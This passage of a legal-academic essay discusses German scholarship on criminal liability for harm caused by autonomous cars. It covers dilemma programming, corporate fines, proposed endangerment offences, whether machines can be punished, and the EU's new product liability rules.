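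However, nobody forces programmers to write such software. Joerden argues that they can refuse, and must, because the prohibition on killing would override any duty to write it. Schuster admits that his examples differ on this point, but replies that refusing would achieve nothing. About three thousand people would still die on German roads every year, and companies abroad might develop the technology instead.

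That is a good reason for the legislature to allow the software, but it does not show that the programmer had no lawful option. The lifeguard escapes punishment because he could not fulfil both duties, while the programmer could have obeyed every prohibition by taking other work. Schuster does not want to accept or reject this solution too early, and he looks for another.

Beck also regards every version of the program as an act, but she finds it plausible to extend the justification for colliding duties to programmers. She would not let them avoid responsibility by leaving unavoidable collisions out of the program or letting a random generator decide, because they can foresee such situations and make a responsible choice. They could also be liable for negligence if more careful programming would have made the car brake in time to prevent the dilemma. Until society or the legislature has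 agreed on rules, she wants the courts to be cautious and, when in doubt, not to punish.

### Lowering everyone's risk in advance

Schuster's other solution relies on permitted risk and does not need a collision of duties. Objective attribution requires a disapproved risk, and perhaps a programmer creates none if his rule makes everyone less likely to die, judged before anyone knows their role in an accident. Schuster posed this as a question in his 2016 slides and called it a conceivable approach in the printed reply. He relies on the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who compare such programming to vaccination. A vaccine may seriously harm a few people, but each person who receives it benefits from the protection.

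The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Schuster. Six people will be present at an unavoidable collision, five in a group and one alone. None knows which place they will have, and all places are equally likely. Each person's risk of death is 5/6 if the car hits the group and 1/6 if it hits the person alone. All six, including the one who turns out to be alone, would therefore choose in advance to spare the group.

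Joerden would keep the car on course rather than aim it at the group. If it is equally likely to be heading for the group or for the single person, his rule gives each of the six people a risk of ½ × 5/6 + ½ × 1/6 = 1/2. Always sparing the group would still reduce this risk to 1/6.

The calculation changes if people have some idea whether they will be alone or in the group. Suppose a postwoman nearly always works alone, so her chance of being the single person is 9/10. Under Joerden's rule her risk remains 1/2, but if the car always spares the group, her risk rises to 9/10. Always sparing the group helps only people whose chance of being alone is below one half. This is a problem for Schuster, because he defends programming that lowers every individual's risk, not just the average risk.

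Schuster adds to the difficulty by saying that manufacturers will want to give passengers some preference, since nobody would buy a car that sacrifices its occupants. That preference would put people who never ride in such cars at greater risk without benefiting them. They might still be safer overall if the cars caused far fewer accidents, but the cars could do that without favouring their passengers.

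Intent is also disputed. Joerden argues that a programmer who accepts a death acts intentionally even if he cannot know the victim, just like someone who plants a time bomb. Hilgendorf does not think makers intend to injure anyone, because they do not know when, where or to whom the accidents will happen. Joerden's comparison is a good answer to Hilgendorf, since the bomb's victims are equally unknown. It is weaker against Schuster's argument. He concedes that a developer can hardly deny accepting the deaths, but a bomb increases the danger to everyone who might pass, while the emergency program is supposed to reduce it.

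Hilgendorf takes a position between Joerden and Schuster. He insists that killing an innocent person is always wrong, but recognises degrees of wrong and wants as few deaths as possible. To show that the number of deaths matters, he imagines software that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. He suggests that even people who refuse to count lives should find this troubling.

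Hilgendorf's rule of fewest deaths applies only if everyone was in the same danger from the start. If three children jump in front of a car and it can hit all three, two of them or one, it should hit one. But if it is heading for three injured people and could avoid them only by swerving into a bystander at the kerb, it should stay on course, because swerving would redistribute the chances of survival. In the garage case, his rule therefore leads to the same result as Joerden's. Hilgendorf considers a maker who follows these rules to be within the permitted risk, although the death remains a wrong to the victim.

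Since 2021, § 1e StVG has required driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above other interests and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. This rules out the preference for children that Schuster had considered for Germany, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice one person to save five.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

These arguments concern rules that a person deliberately writes. In the carpet case, nobody wrote a rule about women with carpets, and the car could have avoided the collision by braking. The makers did not have to choose between two victims, so they cannot invoke a collision of duties. They have to rely on ordinary permitted risk and show that they took the required precautions.

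A car that learned its emergency manoeuvres from recordings of human drivers would be a closer comparison. Suppose it has acquired a tendency to swerve away from lorries and towards cyclists. Beck raises the possibility that a decision cannot be attributed to the makers when it results from training and independent learning instead of "if-then" instructions. She sees less of a problem with dilemmas, because makers can foresee them and program rules for them. Her reasoning suggests that makers who leave these situations to training instead are responsible for that choice. Schuster's point that a programmer acts in every version also applies, since training and releasing a system are acts too.

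Schuster's argument about lower risk is harder to apply to a learning system, because its makers have to find out by testing whom it favours, while a programmer can usually tell this from a written rule. Suppose the old software kills nine pedestrians a year in daylight and one at dusk, while the new software kills two in daylight and four at dusk. Deaths fall from ten to six, but if people walk as much as before, the risk at dusk is four times as high, so a cleaner who always walks home at dusk is worse off. To use Schuster's argument, the makers would need to know how the update affects people like her, which they cannot learn from the total number of deaths.

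A charge of intentional killing would depend on what the makers knew. There would be no basis for it if nobody knew that the software tended to swerve towards cyclists. But if simulations had revealed the tendency and the managers released the software anyway, they would be in much the same position as a programmer who had written the rule himself. Hilgendorf observes that writing algorithms forces people to spell out what used to happen without conscious control, and that this creates responsibility. A company can avoid spelling this out by training the software instead. But permitted risk requires makers to do everything reasonable to reduce harm, so a company that could have run the simulations and chose not to may have been negligent for that reason alone.

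## Corporate fines, new offences and electronic persons

The carpet case can end without a conviction because everyone was careful, or because the prosecution cannot prove who was careless or that the carelessness caused the woman's death. German scholars have discussed fining the company, punishing people for releasing a dangerous system whether or not it hurts anyone, and making the machine liable. Most of these remedies would make proof easier. Very few would cover a case in which nobody was negligent, and those conflict with the guilt principle.

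### Fining the company

German criminal law punishes only human beings. The authorities can fine a company under § 30 of the Regulatory Offences Act (*Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz*, OWiG), but only if a leading person, such as a board member, has committed a linking offence (*Anknüpfungstat*). This is a crime or regulatory offence that breached the company's duties or enriched the company. Under § 130 OWiG, a manager's failure to supervise the business properly is itself such an offence if someone in the business then commits a punishable breach of its duties that proper supervision would have prevented or made much harder.

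If everyone in the carpet case was careful, neither the engineers nor the managers who released the update after proper tests committed an offence. Section 130 does not help the prosecution, because there was no punishable breach that better supervision could have prevented. The company cannot be fined without a linking offence, so the gap in individual liability carries over to it.

The result can be different if someone deleted the dusk footage and nobody knows who. An ordinary engineer is not a leading person, so the company cannot be fined directly for his offence. But the prosecution can argue that a manager supervised the team badly, and it does not have to identify the engineer to do so. It does not have to identify the manager either, as long as it is certain that one of the company's leading people committed the supervisory offence. The company may therefore have to pay a fine even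 though the court would have to acquit each of its employees.

The fine still depends on proof that the deletion led to the death. Section 130 relaxes only the required link between the poor supervision and the employee's breach. If retraining with the missing footage produces eight versions that brake and two that do not, the prosecution cannot establish a negligent killing by anyone. The company could then face a fine only if the deletion also broke another rule that carries its own penalty.

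In 2020, the federal government proposed a separate act on corporate sanctions (*Verbandssanktionengesetz*). The bill still required a crime, so it would have changed nothing for a company whose staff were all careful. It loosened the requirement, though, because a crime by any employee acting for the company would have been enough if managers could have prevented it, or made it much harder, by suitable precautions. The prosecution would not have had to show that a manager was personally to blame for the missing precautions. Companies with average annual turnover above 100 million euros would have faced fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover for intentional crimes and 5 per cent for negligent ones. The governing parties could not agree on the bill, and it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2021. German scholars were still debating the case for a corporate criminal law in 2025.

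Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, a Munich postdoctoral thesis on criminal product liability, recommends a model from European competition law. Under that model, an authority can fine a company if someone acting for it breached the company's duties, without identifying that person or their position. The EU's recent laws on digital markets and digital services contain similar rules. German courts disagreed over whether such rules also apply to data protection fines until the European Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen. The court held that an authority may fine a company without first attributing the breach to a particular person, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

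Ibold justifies the model by arguing that the company itself makes proof difficult, because it divides the work among many people and sells a product that nobody can fully explain. She thinks it fair that the company should bear the consequences, and would not let it excuse itself by saying that employees ignored its internal rules. Her model deals well with the case of the deleted footage, but it does not cover the careful company, because it too requires that someone broke a duty at least negligently.

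Liability for organisational fault would go a little further. The court would ask whether the company as a whole had the procedures of a well-run company. Suppose that the labelling firm, the test team and the managers each had good reason to rely on the others, and nobody checked whether the system had lost an ability in the update. It might be hard to call any one of them negligent, but the company was badly organised. This rule would cover some cases in which no individual is to blame, but not those in which the organisation was also sound.

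The objection is that a company cannot be guilty. In German doctrine, guilt means that a person chose to do wrong and could have chosen otherwise, and a company makes no choices apart from those of its staff. The criminal lawyer Lasse Quarck takes this view in his 2025 dissertation. According to Spilgies's highly critical review, *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck* (2026), Quarck holds that guilt must mean more than being the author of an event and presupposes a morally free individual.

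A related objection is that companies cannot feel punishment. Gless (2017), in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person*, notes that lawyers have got round this with the intuition that a fine "hurts" a business that exists to make money. She adds that the fine must be very high to hurt, citing the roughly 15 billion that Volkswagen was expected to pay in the United States over its diesel scandal. Ibold largely avoids both objections by proposing regulatory fines, which carry less moral blame than a criminal sentence.

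In his 2016 slides, Schuster lists criminal risks for keepers, "drivers", manufacturers, developers and the systems themselves. He does not discuss fines against companies or new criminal offences.

### Punishing the danger instead of the death

The legislature could make even careful manufacturers punishable by making it a crime to sell any AI product that later causes harm. Ibold concedes that this would be effective. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove negligence, and manufacturers would have a reason to take more care than the law demands or to release fewer systems. She nevertheless rejects it, partly because of the guilt principle and partly because criminal law may punish only conduct that the law forbids. A criminal statute therefore cannot permit a sale and then imprison the manufacturer for it, although a civil statute can permit the sale of a car on condition that the manufacturer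 pays for any injuries.

Most proposals therefore concern endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a danger. For example, § 316 StGB applies to drunk driving even if the driver hits no one. Hilgendorf has suggested an offence of putting dangerous products on the market without adequate safeguards. Lohmann, in a 2021 book that Ibold discusses, considered one for systems that keep learning after their release. Both thought the legislature could make punishment depend on whether harm follows, without requiring proof that the defendant's carelessness caused it.

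German law already has an offence of this kind. Anyone who takes part in a brawl in which someone dies can be punished under § 231 StGB, even if no witness can tell whose blow was fatal. Under such an offence, the prosecution in the carpet case would have to prove that a manager released the update without adequate safeguards and that a car running it killed the woman. It would no longer matter that two of the ten retrained versions would also have hit her. Ibold regards this as the main advantage and cites Maximilian Münster (2022) in support.

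The criminal lawyer Georg Freund had earlier proposed a broader offence covering all products. It would punish anyone responsible for putting a product on the market, or leaving it there, if the product is liable to injure people or is strongly suspected of being so. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison, or three for negligence. Freund borrowed the idea from the German law on medicines, which bans the sale of a drug as soon as there is good reason to suspect it is harmful.

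These offences would still not apply to a careful company. Ibold argues that German criminal law cannot forbid what an equal or higher law allows. If EU rules permit the sale of a learning system that meets certain safety requirements, a German court would have to acquit a maker who met them. The court would therefore have to define carelessness as it does for negligent killing. The new offences would spare the prosecution some difficult proof but would not make more conduct wrongful.

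Ibold thinks the legislature could constitutionally create a general endangerment offence for AI products, but advises against it. She does not consider such products more dangerous than others as a class, and the offence would cover harmless applications too. Making punishment depend on actual harm would narrow the offence, but would bring back the conflict with the guilt principle, since the defendant might be punished for a death that his carelessness did not cause. Some scholars reject the brawl offence for the same reason, while others accept it because the death only limits who is punished for conduct that was already wrong. Lohmann also decided against the offence she had considered, because she saw criminal law as a last resort.

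Milan Schäfer, whose thesis on makers' liability found only a few gaps in present law, is also sceptical of an endangerment offence. Such an offence could cover the assistant who mislabels images for a colleague to approve, since it would not matter whether his mistake led to the death. Schiemann shares Schäfer's doubts because the offence would apply so long before any harm. They have a point, as an offence broad enough to catch the assistant could also make everyday carelessness in labelling firms a crime. Schäfer thinks adapting existing road traffic offences to autonomous driving is more promising, but leaves the details to others.

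The case for new rules is stronger at European level. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, note that the EU has harmonised technical standards for automated cars but has left criminal liability almost untouched. They see two ways to deal with the resulting gap. Society can accept some risk because it expects safer roads in the long run, or legislatures can create criminal provisions for the people or companies that make, use or oversee AI systems. Gless and Ligeti prefer new provisions, and warn that support for robots could collapse if nobody answers for the harm robots cause.

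Gless and Ligeti compare the maker of an unpredictable car to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are wild and uncontrollable, because that is why he should have kept it locked up. The comparison fits a maker who takes no precautions, but it fits less well if the car has passed official approval, since no authority would approve releasing a tiger. They seem to recognise this difference. They would treat makers who comply with strict EU standards as having fulfilled their duty of care, although everyone knows that some danger remains. The public would then bear that risk, much as it does with ordinary cars.

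Fines for breaking specific safety rules are a more modest option. Ibold supports fines for breaching the AI Act whether or not anyone is hurt. If the legislature wants criminal penalties at all, Ibold would reserve them for the uses of AI that the Act bans outright. The maximum fine under the Act is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned uses, and 15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of the duties for high-risk systems. These fines would not help in the carpet case, because the Act largely exempts vehicles. But the EU's vehicle safety regulation also requires penalties, and Gless and Ligeti point out that it lets each country choose between administrative and criminal ones.

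Such fines would be most useful for enforcing record-keeping, since a missing log is not enough for a charge of negligent killing. If the law required companies to log who changed the training data, an inspector could fine a company without such a log before anyone died. After an accident, the log might show who deleted the footage.

### Punishing the machine

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal concerned civil liability. An electronic person with assets or insurance could pay compensation, but punishment requires more because it expresses blame.

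Gless describes a case in which people might want to blame a machine. For six months, a self-driving taxi has received bad ratings from passengers in a hurry, and no child has ever run in front of it. It learns to put speed ahead of watching a child playing at the roadside, and one day it runs a child over. Nobody programmed it to do this. Gless does not rule out that a country may one day want to punish such a robot, but she thinks today's robots lack the necessary abilities.

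Gless's main requirement is moral self-reflection. Drawing on John Locke, Immanuel Kant and Hannah Arendt, she argues that criminal law can address only someone who can look back on an act and judge that they should have acted differently. Such a person can also question their own wishes, for example by asking whether it would be better not to want chocolate, while the taxi can only measure how well it did its task. Gless adds that a punishment has to be something the offender, or at least the people around it, would experience as an evil. She can imagine switching a robot off permanently or making it work for the community, but nobody knows what remorse would be like for a machine.

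Her article pays tribute to the legal philosopher Kurt Seelmann, who once drafted, not entirely seriously, a rule for electronic persons. The rule would apply only when no human or company could be held responsible for an offence. The robot would face a lifelong electronic pillory or, in less serious cases, up to a week without power.

Schuster would not make autonomous systems criminally liable even under future law, but he gives no reasons for this in his slides. According to Spilgies, most German authors agree with him.

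The other side can draw on the functional view of guilt associated with the criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs. On this view, society attributes guilt to people because their crimes call the validity of the law into question, and punishment reaffirms the law. Guilt does not depend on what happens in the offender's mind. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder took up this view in a 2017 article on the responsibility of robots, which leaves open the possibility of society one day treating a robot as an offender whose conduct challenges the law. Spilgies replies that at present people do not regard a robot as an equal who could pose such a challenge. He also lists Simmler's 2025 book among the works that reject independent criminal liability for AI, now and in future.

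Neither of the two dissertations that argue for sanctioning machines makes a clear case for punishing them. Lisa Möllenbeck sees a "retribution gap" and a human need to punish AI when no person is responsible. But Schiemann (2026), in *Lisa Möllenbeck*, reports that Möllenbeck considers AI still too different from humans to commit offences and doesn't think making it an electronic person would solve the problem. Möllenbeck proposes that the state reprogram a harmful system or order its maker to do so, as a kind of disciplinary measure and expressly not as a punishment. Schiemann doubts that people feel the need Möllenbeck describes. Schiemann also objects that disciplinary law deals with breaches of duty by members of an institution, such as civil servants, and would prefer a form of liability law combined with powers of inspection.

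Quarck goes further and wants a legal status for "strong" AI, which would match human abilities and which he expects to be decades away. Such AI could then be liable under the Criminal Code or a separate code for AI. He argues that the public would lose trust in the law if harmful acts by AI had no consequences. At the end of the book, however, he doubts whether a sanction against AI could be a criminal punishment, since a machine is not an equal member of society. He suggests a preventive measure or a new kind of sanction instead.

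Spilgies considers this reversal the book's central contradiction. He also finds the argument about public trust circular, because the law loses authority only if people already see the machine as someone who can defy it. Otherwise, he writes, the same reasoning would justify punishing children. He adds that Quarck treats AI as unpredictable when arguing that it can be guilty, but as easy to reprogram when explaining how to punish it.

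In the carpet case, perception software that sorts images into people and road signs would not qualify as strong AI under Quarck's proposal. The software could be reprogrammed, but the maker would already have to withdraw the faulty update because of its duty to deal with known dangers. Calling such a fix a sanction would add little for the dead woman's family and could let the people behind the machine shift the blame to it.

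### Compensation under the new product liability rules

The keeper's insurer has to compensate the family with or without these reforms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make it easier for the insurer to recover the money from the maker. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The German Ministry of Justice published a draft implementing law in September 2025.

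Gless and Ligeti report that the Commission had admitted it was doubtful whether the 1985 directive applied to automated driving products. The new directive expressly covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates under their control, as happened in the carpet case. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless, so it does not matter whether better training data would have saved the woman.

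Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it remains excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A criminal court could not convict on such a presumption, because it has to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. The same expert report on the update might therefore be enough for the insurer to recover its money but not for the prosecutor to make a case.

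Ibold wants fines as well as compensation, partly because compensation depends on the injured party bringing a claim. The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The maker in the carpet case would probably struggle to use this defence if a test on earlier scenes would have revealed the problem. If no test could have revealed it, the keeper's insurer would have to bear the loss itself.
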